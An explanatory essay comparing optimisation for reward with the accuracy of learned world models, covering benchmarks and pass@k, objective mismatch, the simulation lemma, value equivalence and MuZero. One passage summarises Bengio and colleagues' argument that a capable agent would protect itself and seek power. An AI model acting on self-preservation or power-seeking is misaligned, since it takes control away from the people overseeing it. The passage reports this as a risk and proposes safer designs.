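# Optimisation, Model Accuracy and What Benchmark Scores Say About Capability

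## What effectiveness, model accuracy and capability mean

Two common ways to judge an artificial intelligence system are by its effectiveness and by its model accuracy. Effectiveness is how well the system achieves the goal, or collects the reward, that its designers set. Model accuracy is how closely its predictions about its surroundings match what happens. The two often rise together because better predictions usually improve decisions, but one can rise without the other, as a household thermostat shows.

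NetLogo's *Thermostat*, a small teaching simulation, reduces the device to one rule that turns the heater on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off once the room reaches it. The rule uses only the set temperature and the thermometer reading. It doesn't account for the insulation, the strength of the heater, or the delay before new heat reaches the thermometer, so the temperature keeps swinging around the target. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a theoretical paper on control, classes this as a bounded cycle, in which a simple on/off thermostat lacks the internal model that exact regulation would need but still keeps the temperature within limits. The thermostat is therefore effective for someone who wants a warm room.

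How successful a system is depends on how its goal is defined. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give the example of a thermostat that counts as good if it keeps the temperature between 19 and 25 °C. The same thermostat fails if the band is narrowed to a tenth of a degree. The researchers add that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the model attributed to it may be trivial. Calling the thermostat model-free therefore means that it has no model worth checking against the facts.

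### States, actions and rewards

The standard terms for goals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions bring reward. The thermostat illustrates each term.

The environment is everything outside the decision rule, here the room, the heater and the weather. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, say 18 °C inside and 3 °C outside with the heater off. An action is a choice open to the system, here having the heater on or off for the next minute. A transition probability is the chance that a particular state comes next, given the present state and the action. With the heater on, the room might warm by 0.2 °C with probability 0.8 and stay as it is with probability 0.2, because people sometimes leave the door open. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions. A reward is a number attached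 to each step, for instance 1 for each minute the room is between 19 and 25 °C and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards, so an hour with 54 minutes in that range has a return of 54.

In symbols, s is a state and a an action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, and R(s, a) is the reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return from a starting state s₀:

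V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

E is the average over all the ways the episode could go when π picks the actions and P determines what follows. Many treatments also multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less.

This notation assumes that the system observes the whole state, but a device with one thermometer does not. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) starts from the more realistic case, in which the system receives only partial observations and the policy selects actions based on past observations and actions.

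In this setting, effectiveness means V_π, which depends on P, the way the environment actually behaves, and not on any estimate of P. A system can therefore have a high V_π without making any predictions. Model-free reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy directly from experience of reward. Model-based methods learn an estimate of P, or start from a given one, and use it to compare possible courses of action before taking one.

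### Two things called accuracy

A learned estimate of this kind is a world model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a learned function that takes the present state and an action and returns a predicted next state and reward. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes systems that only generate plausible video of the future, because video that doesn't depend on the robot's action is of little use for choosing between two movements.

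Others use "world model" more loosely. Zhu counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) focuses on whether a network represents the world's current state, and leaves the effects of actions to future work. "Internal representation" is a better name for that, because a network could represent a chessboard correctly and still be bad at predicting how a move will change it.

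The accuracy of a world model, also called its fidelity, has several measures. The simplest is one-step error. Give the model a real state and a real action, and compare its prediction with the state that followed. Over N such comparisons the mean squared error is

(1/N) Σ (ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁)²

where ŝ is the prediction and s the outcome.

Where a model gives probabilities, the usual measure is log-likelihood, which is the sum over all observations of the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A model scores −0.11 on an outcome it gave a probability of 0.9 and −4.61 on one it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes lower the total sharply.

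Error over many steps also matters for planning. To forecast twenty minutes ahead, a model that predicts one minute at a time must use each prediction as the input for the next, so its errors carry forward. If every step adds 0.1 °C of error and nothing damps it, the forecast is 2 °C too warm after twenty steps, although the one-step error never exceeds 0.1 °C. *World Models* notes that the developers of PlaNet, a system that learns to predict from images, treated this compounding as a long-standing difficulty. Low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate enough for long plans.

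Accuracy on a test is the share of a fixed set of questions that a system gets right. Unlike model accuracy, it requires no prediction about any environment. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map of the streets. When the Harvard and MIT researchers studying it blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. The model was excellent at giving correct routes on the open grid, but it was a poor world model of Manhattan, which would have to predict which junction comes next for every turn at every junction.

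### How language models are trained and tested

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split a large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network so that it gives a high probability to each token given those before it. In post-training, they train the network on examples of the responses they want, and then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a program or another network scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the network is the policy. Murphy distinguishes rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for the right final answer to a sum, from rewards that come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human or other judgements.

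This recipe uses both of the yardsticks above, at different stages. Text prediction maximises log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, while reinforcement learning maximises reward. The first stage rewards predicting text, which does not by itself show that it produces a world model or that the second stage spoils one. Zhu points out that much of that text describes actions and their consequences, so a network may learn a good deal about how the world works. But Zhu also warns that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions of what an action will do, especially under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches.

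A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early and influential one, HumanEval, to test OpenAI's Codex model. It has 164 programming problems. Each gives the name and inputs of a function with a short description in English, such as a request to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the function, and the answer counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks called unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the public code used to train Codex already contained solutions to many existing problems, a hazard known as contamination. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8%. Any such score measures the model together with its harness, the software that sets the prompt,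 the tools and the number of retries during the test.

### Capability, transfer and pass@k

People care about those 164 functions almost entirely as evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do across the whole range of tasks that a claim refers to, such as writing short Python functions on request. A score describes performance on one sample of that range.

Transfer is improvement on tasks that the training or tuning did not target. When Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct, self-contained functions, its single-attempt score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. HumanEval problems require exactly that sort of function, so the rise is weak evidence of transfer. APPS is another set of coding problems, most of which require complete programs that read their own input, so a rise there after the same training would have been better evidence.

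The number of attempts matters too. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. One could estimate it by making k attempts and looking, but for a single problem that yields only a yes or a no, and the result jumps about from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

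then average over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is thus the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. There are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of attempts, of which C(7, 2) = 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. For the same ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating pass@2 directly from the success rate of 0.3 gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)², or 0.51. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased, giving estimates that are too low on average.

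*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives two conditions for using the pass@k formula. The n samples must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. The paper criticises evaluators who set n to the number of test cases run on a single submission, because a submission is only one sample regardless of how many tests it is run on.

Raising k can greatly increase a score without changing the model. Codex went from 28.8% with one sample to 70.2% with a hundred. For one of the problems that Chen and colleagues print, a single sample passes with probability 0.005, so the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent samples is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Here k is a form of optimisation power, meaning how hard a procedure searches for a high value of its objective, and the unit tests do the selecting. Without the tests, much of the gain disappears.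 The version of Codex with the extra training scored 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of a hundred samples, but 44.5% when they picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Which figure better describes the system's capability depends on whether its user can check the answers.

### Three questions in one

Critics of AI research sometimes ask whether the field has become too good at optimising and too careless about modelling the world accurately. Once the terms are defined, this becomes three questions, and evidence on one does not necessarily settle the others.

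Mathematics and experiments can both help determine whether training for reward leaves a system with a poor world model. The thermostat shows only that a system can achieve an easy goal without a good model. A system might need a good model to achieve a harder goal or a wide range of goals.

Whether research neglects fidelity depends on what people choose to build, measure and publish. According to Quanta Magazine, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, three of the field's best-known researchers, all regard world models as essential, and every large AI laboratory is keen to develop them. This interest is evidence against a general claim of neglect, but it doesn't show that researchers check how accurate their world models are.

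Whether gains on benchmarks show gains in capability is a question about measurement, so it would arise even if every system had a perfect world model. When the extra training raised Codex's score on HumanEval from 28.8% to 37.7%, the model may have become better at programming in general, or only at writing the particular kind of function that HumanEval tests. We cannot tell which from the score alone.

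## The claim that research favours optimisation over accurate models

Critics of current AI research argue that researchers train systems to raise a chosen score and publish when it rises, but seldom check whether the systems predict their surroundings correctly, because the score doesn't directly depend on it. Such a system, they say, can do very well at the task it was trained for and then fail when circumstances change, whereas a system with an accurate world model could work out a new course of action. Some animals seem able to do this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. A rat that had learned only which turns led to food would have needed luck to find those shortcuts.

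Several well-known researchers make parts of this argument, but their complaints differ enough that one could accept some and reject others.

### The critics

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues wrote that recent work in their field had "mostly focused" on more advanced function approximators and planning schemes, and had done little to develop the general framework. The function approximators are neural networks that learn to predict the next state, and the planning schemes use those predictions to choose actions.

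The remark by Lambert and colleagues about the field's priorities supports the claim less than it seems to. Better function approximators are usually meant to make world models more accurate, so a field working on approximators and planners was working on both accuracy and optimisation. Lambert and colleagues thought the field had neglected the connection between the two. Researchers trained a model to give a high likelihood to the next state, then used it to pursue reward, assuming that improving the likelihood would also improve the reward. The team's experiments cast doubt on that assumption. The remark is also a passing judgement on one branch of AI in 2020, not a finding based on a count of papers.

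Yoshua Bengio objects to giving AI systems goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the leading companies are concentrating on agents, which plan and act by themselves. A sufficiently capable agent, they say, would probably protect itself and seek power, because both help with almost any goal. They propose instead building a "Scientist AI", which would explain what it observes and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

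The design has two parts. What Bengio and colleagues call the world model is broader than a predictor of the next state: it generates theories about what caused the data. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The weight of each theory follows Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term, the prior, falls exponentially with the length of the theory in bits. If it halves with each extra bit, a theory ten bits longer than a rival that fits the data equally well gets 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The system answers a question by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories of equal length fit the data equally well, but one predicts that a new drug is harmless and the other that it will certainly harm the patient. An ordinary network may settle on either theory and be confident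 in it. The weighted average gives a 50% chance of harm, and a safety check built on the system could block any action whose chance of harm exceeds a set threshold.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the predictor at the centre of this design. The predictor's training data keep the statement "someone claimed x" separate from x itself, which makes it less likely to imitate what people say. Training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers once people use them. Under these and other assumptions, the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm when its safety check is in place.

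The proof leaves out misuse and honest mistakes that come from too little data. It also measures safety against the Bayesian estimate, the best that the data and the prior allow, rather than against the truth. A predictor could match that estimate exactly and still miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The researchers also state what labelling claims must achieve but give no algorithm for achieving it, so the system remains a plan.

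Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants better world models for a different reason. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a system with a world model can plan for a situation it has never encountered, while a language model needs training for each kind of situation. He went further in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, where he told researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. A system using this method predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, starts on the best one, and plans again as new observations arrive. He would keep reinforcement learning for cases where a plan doesn't have the predicted result and the model needs correcting.

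LeCun still wants machines to optimise. Planning is a search for the actions that best meet an objective, and one of his complaints about language models is that they don't search enough. He grants that some now generate many candidate answers and select the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. His 2022 position paper, summarised by Wollowski (2024) in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes machines that follow intrinsic objectives instead of external rewards. Unlike Bengio, who would keep the predictor but remove the goals, LeCun wants a system that pursues goals using a better predictor.

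LeCun does not want a model that is accurate about everything. His example is the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. He thinks models of video should also leave out detail, because nobody knows how to compute a useful probability for every possible next frame. The method he favours, a joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, trains one network to compress the input and another to predict the compressed version of what comes next. But if the first network gives the same output for every input, the second can predict it perfectly even though the pair has learned nothing. Low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a model is accurate when the system also sets its own prediction targets, unless the training forces it to keep the information that matters.

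Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws on the philosophy of science in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* to distinguish epistemic rigour, which establishes scientific understanding, from operational rigour, which makes systems perform reliably. He argues that operational rigour dominates deep learning because researchers can train systems directly on the measures by which they judge progress. Medical researchers can't do this, for practical and ethical reasons, and in physics and traditional engineering, theory guides the design. Nguyen regards the imbalance as a product of history that a later approach might reverse. Symbolic AI, an earlier approach based on explicit rules, let researchers trace what a program was doing, but its programs failed outside carefully restricted settings.

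However, it is the researchers' understanding that Nguyen finds lacking. Engineers fully understand thermostats, which have no world model, and a network might forecast the weather very well without anyone understanding how. So Nguyen could be right about deep learning even if AI systems have excellent world models.

### The case for putting performance first

The opposing case begins with the failure of hand-built models. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s described in Quanta Magazine, used a small model of blocks on a table to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Such models couldn't cope with more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look again doesn't need a stored description of the room, which may be out of date anyway. A thermostat works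 on the same principle. But looking again reveals only what has already happened, so it helps little when the robot needs to know the result of an irreversible action beforehand.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin. He argued that researchers kept trying to build in their own knowledge of a problem, which took time away from methods that improve with more computing power. His examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.

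Sutton's argument allows for world models. He rejects knowledge that people put in by hand, including simple ways of thinking about space and objects, and wants methods that discover such things for themselves. A method that learns a world model from experience would qualify, and Sutton designed one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) lists his Dyna of 1991, an architecture for "learning, planning, and reacting", and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) still cites it for the idea that an agent can plan or learn from predicted consequences without acting in the real environment. Deep search in chess also depends on a world model, which is perfect because the rules determine which position follows each move.

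A stronger argument for putting performance first is the track record of systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output with no separate model in between. LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, nearly every mobile speech system used a neural network. Transcribing a sentence doesn't require predicting the consequences of an action, so these systems lost little by having no world model.

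Where consequences do matter, the record is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that model-based methods dominate in games and simulations, where the system is given the model. The rules of Go, for example, fit on one page of code, and a program can use them to generate any number of practice games. They concede that these methods have generally done less well where a system has to learn its world model. They suggest that the models haven't yet been rich enough and that the techniques for reasoning with them are young. They may be right, but the record would look the same if learning how the world works were harder, in many settings, than learning what to do in it.

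Goals can also help determine what is worth modelling. The world is too complicated to model in full, and a robot that washes dishes needs a model of how plates break but not of the weather. Lambert and colleagues accept a version of this point, namely that a world model can be effective for one task without being accurate everywhere.

### How much effort goes into prediction

Developers first train every large language model to predict text. In his lecture, LeCun puts a typical training set at 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. If predicting text counts as modelling the world, the AI industry has invested enormously in predictive accuracy, and the general claim that AI research neglects prediction is false.

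The critics reply that text is the wrong thing to predict. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model represents human language, while Scientist AI would represent the world. They class the training of language models as "model-free" because it produces no explicit hypotheses about causes. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes through the optic nerves, slightly more than the 90 trillion bytes of text in the training set, and the child's data come from the physical world.

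That comparison shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but not how much a network can learn about the world from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this question as contested and reports LeCun's view that current language models lack world models in principle. This leaves the narrower complaint that researchers put too little work into predicting the consequences of actions.

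Even this claim has become harder to maintain now that world models attract large investments. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, reports that World Labs, the company of the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, has raised roughly as much. She says world models have moved from a niche idea to a central focus of the field. Large laboratories are also working on them. Google has previewed Project Genie, which generates photorealistic environments that respond to a user. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a network trained on enough video, simulation and other data will form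 a world model by itself.

Not all of this money goes towards accuracy. LeCun says a world model should not be a simulator, a digital twin or a video generator, and several of the companies in Goldman's article make something of that kind. Decart generates video that responds to the user frame by frame, for uses such as virtual clothes-fitting. A company could sell that service without getting much of the physics right, and one of Decart's founding researchers told Goldman that the challenge was to generate the video fast enough. Odyssey does aim to predict how the world changes over time. It has needed one Nvidia H200 chip, which costs up to $40,000, for each user who reaches its Odyssey 2 model through the programming interface.

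Paper counts have a similar weakness. LeCun told his audience that a Google Scholar search for JEPA returned more than 1,300 papers. That indicates an active research community, but the search also finds papers that merely mention the term. The number also means little without the totals for competing approaches.

The split of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning seems a better measure, but how to interpret it depends on what counts as modelling the world. Suppose a company spends 60% of its training compute on predicting text and 40% on reinforcement learning. Its investment in accurate models is 60% if text prediction counts and zero if only predictions about actions do. Some work also belongs in both categories. David Ha, whose 2018 paper with Jürgen Schmidhuber inspired many of the current projects, describes agents that practise inside a simulated version of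 reality, which is reinforcement learning in a learned world model.

These figures don't settle whether AI research puts too little effort into accurate models, but they make it implausible that the effort is small in absolute terms.

### What researchers check

A field could spend billions on world models without finding out how accurate they are. The evidence on this is more direct, though thin. Lambert and colleagues wrote that model-based reinforcement learning "rarely tests" how well a learned model generalises. They explain this by comparing it with system identification, the older engineering practice of learning a model of a machine from its behaviour. Engineers doing system identification try to collect data from the machine's whole range of operation so that they can reuse the model for any task. A reinforcement learning system collects most of its data while pursuing one goal,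 and its developers judge it by the reward. For example, a heating controller's model of a room, learned in January, may be badly wrong about July, and no test in January would reveal the error.

Nguyen describes a related problem in which researchers treat a good benchmark score as a sign of wider ability, although a network can score well by using the wrong cues. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. He also suggests, without testing the idea, that AI systems may still be bad at learning continually over long periods partly because there is no strong benchmark for it. If so, the lack of a benchmark can lead researchers to neglect an ability because they have no score to improve.

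The industry, by contrast, closely measures how well its models predict text. Nguyen points to scaling laws, which are formulas relating a network's final loss to its size, its data and its computing power. For a language model, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower loss means better predictions of the next token. The formulas hold across many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to forecast the loss before a large training run.

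Predictions about actions can be checked in an equivalent way. LeCun and Manyika discuss using a world model for virtual experiments: setting the state of the modelled world, choosing a series of interventions, recording the predicted result, then carrying out the real experiment and comparing. LeCun also proposes that the system estimate how reliable each prediction is, so that it can try the actions whose results it is least sure of and correct itself. This takes more work than scoring text, where the next word is already available, because somebody has to move the robot's arm or run the chemical reaction often enough, and in enough different conditions, to find where the model is wrong.

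## Why better predictions do not always give better decisions

A world model's average error doesn't show which situations it predicts badly. The average can be small even when the model gets wrong one prediction on which a whole task depends, or large only because of errors in situations that the system never meets. Developers nevertheless train most world models to reduce average error and hope that this will lead to better decisions. Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch.

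### Two objectives in one loop

A typical model-based reinforcement learning system first acts in its environment and records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. It then fits a world model to these records, and a planner uses the model to search for actions with a high predicted reward. The system carries out those actions, adds the results to its records and repeats the cycle.

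Lambert and colleagues write the fitting and the planning as separate maximisations:

Fitting: choose θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Planning: choose a₀, …, a_T to maximise E[ r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, p_θ is the probabilities it predicts, and T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The average E is taken over the model's predictions because the planner has no other information about future steps. The reward r appears only in the planning line, so the fitting gives no extra weight to the predictions that a plan will depend on.

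Suppose a world model makes 100 predictions, each giving the probability that some action succeeds. Only two of them matter for the current choice between going left and going right. The true probability of success is 0.55 for going left and 0.45 for going right.

| | Left (true 0.55) | Right (true 0.45) | Error on each of the other 98 | Mean error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.0012 | right |
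| World model B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.294 | left |

Suppose two world models each make 100 predictions, two of which are the probabilities of success from going left and going right. The true values are 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right. World model A is wrong only on these two, estimating 0.49 for left and 0.51 for right, so its mean error is 0.0012. A planner using A goes right and succeeds 45% of the time. World model B gets these two right but is off by 0.3 on the other 98, so its mean error is 245 times as large. A planner using B goes left and succeeds 55% of the time. More training might not improve the choice made with A at once. If A's estimates moved to 0.499 for left and 0.501 for right, its error would fall, but the planner would still go right.

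Better predictions usually improve decisions, because smaller errors are less likely to reverse the ranking of two actions. But a learning system has little data about actions it seldom takes, and a planner tends to choose actions that its model overrates, so errors may not be rare in the predictions that determine the decision.

### Likelihood and reward in experiments

Lambert and colleagues looked for a mismatch between prediction accuracy and reward in two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, and in half cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. The researchers trained 1,000 world models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, then compared each model's log-likelihood with the average reward a planner achieved using it. They measured the likelihood on three kinds of data: expert runs, data the learning system had collected itself, and data spread over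 the whole range of states and actions.

On the expert runs, controllers tended to earn more reward when their models assigned the data a higher likelihood. The correlation weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on the data that covered all of it. This fits the example above, since a test on expert runs mostly scores the predictions that a good controller needs.

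The researchers say that likelihood and reward should correlate perfectly if the usual assumptions hold. That standard seems too strict. Cartpole's reward levels off at about 180, so once a model is good enough, further accuracy cannot raise the reward. In one of their experiments, the reward reached its maximum well before the prediction loss reached its minimum, so the extra training was wasted but did no harm.

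They found stronger evidence in another test, where they took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. A small change to a model's parameters can therefore make it much worse for control without lowering its likelihood. Because they searched for such a change deliberately, the test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model like this.

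One remedy is to multiply the loss on each transition by a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from the nearest point on an expert's path. A transition two units away counts about 14% as much as one on the path. This helped the system learn cartpole from small datasets, but made results more variable on large ones. Models trained only on points very near the path did worse, because the cart strays from the path in practice and the model must predict what happens there. The method also needs the best path in advance, and finding that path is much of the problem.

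More recent work finds the mismatch in newer kinds of system. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) measures it in a JEPA, the architecture LeCun favours. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers repeat the mistake when they rate a robot's world model mainly by the visual quality of its predicted video. For language agents, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports that higher prediction accuracy doesn't necessarily improve task performance.

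### What the simulation lemma guarantees

If a model's errors are small enough everywhere, they can't do much damage. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, makes this precise. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give a later version:

|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ C√ε_m + 2C√ε_π, where C = √2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)²

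J_real(π) is the discounted return that policy π earns in the real environment, and J_model(π) is the return that the world model predicts for it. R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. The model error ε_m is the average log-likelihood lost by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, over the states and actions in the data. Fitting by maximum likelihood reduces this error, which is the usual justification for the method. ε_π limits how much the policy's choices in any state may differ from those of the policy that collected the data.

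The lemma compares prediction with reality for one policy at a time, but it also limits how much worse a planner's choice can be than the best policy. Suppose the model's prediction for every policy is within b of the true value. At worst, the prediction is b too high for the policy the planner picks and b too low for the best policy, so the chosen policy is at most 2b worse than the best. World model A's predictions are off by 0.06 for each direction, so planning with it can lower the chance of success by at most 0.12, and the actual loss is 0.10. World model B's predictions are exact for both directions, so the planner picks the better one.

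The guarantee becomes very loose over many steps, because the bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100, yet C is about 14,000. With a model error of 0.01 and a policy identical to the one that collected the data, the lemma guarantees only that the prediction is within 1,400 of the truth. Reducing that to 10 would require a model error of about 0.0000005.

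It also matters where the errors occur. Because ε_m is an average over the data, a model can be exact in 999 recorded situations, badly wrong in one, and still have a small ε_m. A new policy may encounter that one situation constantly. The lemma accounts for this with ε_π, which grows as the policy departs from past behaviour, so its guarantee is strongest for a policy that hardly changes anything. But Wei and colleagues point out that the aim is usually to improve quickly on the old policy. They add that in a complex environment ε_m may never reach zero, even with unlimited data, if the network can't represent how the environment works.

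The lemma guarantees a small loss when errors are small, but the loss can also be small when errors are large, as with world model B.

### Models that are right only where it matters

If only some predictions affect decisions, a developer could train the model to get those right and ignore the rest. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. It relies on a value function v, which gives each state a number, normally the return to expect from there. Many planning methods improve v by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

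T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

E is the average over the actions A that policy π might take in state s and the states S′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will behave identically with either model.

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the value function v is 4 for X and 8 for Y, an average of 6. A model that always predicts a third state, Z, gives the same value update as the true environment if v(Z) = 6 and the predicted reward is right. Yet its next-state prediction is always wrong, and its log-likelihood is minus infinity because it assigns zero probability to both X and Y. If we add a second value function, perhaps for a different goal, that is 0 for X and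 Y and 5 for Z, the model gives an expected value of 5 when the correct value is 0, so it is no longer equivalent to the environment for both functions.

Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the true model is left. With |S| states, |A| actions, known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities of an equivalent model can vary in at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. For 10 states, 4 actions and 4 policies, that limit is 200 dimensions with 5 functions and zero with 10.

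They also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a model that would serve the purpose perfectly, even when the network could represent it, because maximising likelihood produces a compromise across all possible uses. They collected data with random actions, trained small models by maximum likelihood and by value equivalence, and tested the resulting policies. The value-equivalent models did better in every comparison they show for two simple games, and the advantage was especially large where they restricted the models most.

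Wei and colleagues describe a later method of this kind that reached much the same solutions as maximum likelihood when the networks were large, but did better when the networks were small or when the researchers added irrelevant details to the state. The benefit may therefore come mainly from saving network capacity.

### What MuZero's model can predict

MuZero is the best-known system built on this idea. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it set the state of the art on Atari video games and played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the real rules of each game, whereas MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state and learns to predict how each action changes that state.

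MuZero predicts the reward, the value of the position and the choice of move, and is trained by comparing these predictions with real play and with the results of its own search. Training does not require the hidden state to match the next board, so MuZero can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. Grimm and colleagues class MuZero as an example of value equivalence. They suggest that it performs so well because it trains on many policies and many functions at once.

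In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. Predictions a short way ahead were almost exact, but the error grew with each further step. This happened even for the policy that had produced the training data, so the models were not fully value equivalent for that policy either.

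The models were worse at predicting unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. ranked every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, by how likely the agent was to take it, and found that the models' errors were larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the policies that the same agents learned later. A planner can hardly find a better policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy will do better.

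To test this, the researchers ran the planner without MuZero's policy network, which suggests promising moves, and without its separate value network, so that the results would depend on the world model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the unguided search failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the real rules. When the researchers restored the policy network's suggestions, planning improved on that network's own choices by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

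Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the policy network both speeds up MuZero's search and keeps it among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This helps explain how MuZero can be highly effective with a model that is unreliable elsewhere. The tests used small games with no randomness, so they don't establish how accurate MuZero's model of Go is.

### What the remedies cost

Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on objective mismatch into four families, the largest of which is value equivalence. The weakness of value equivalence is that the system has to learn the value function as well as the model. Early in training, the value estimates can be far off, and the model then learns to fit bad estimates.

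Distribution correction mostly extends the re-weighting that Lambert and colleagues tried, but does not need an expert's path. If a record is three times as common under the current policy as in the data, it might count three times as much. The weights change with the policy, so the model stays accurate about current behaviour. But the system usually has to estimate these ratios with another network, and a network trained on past data may be wrong about a new policy.

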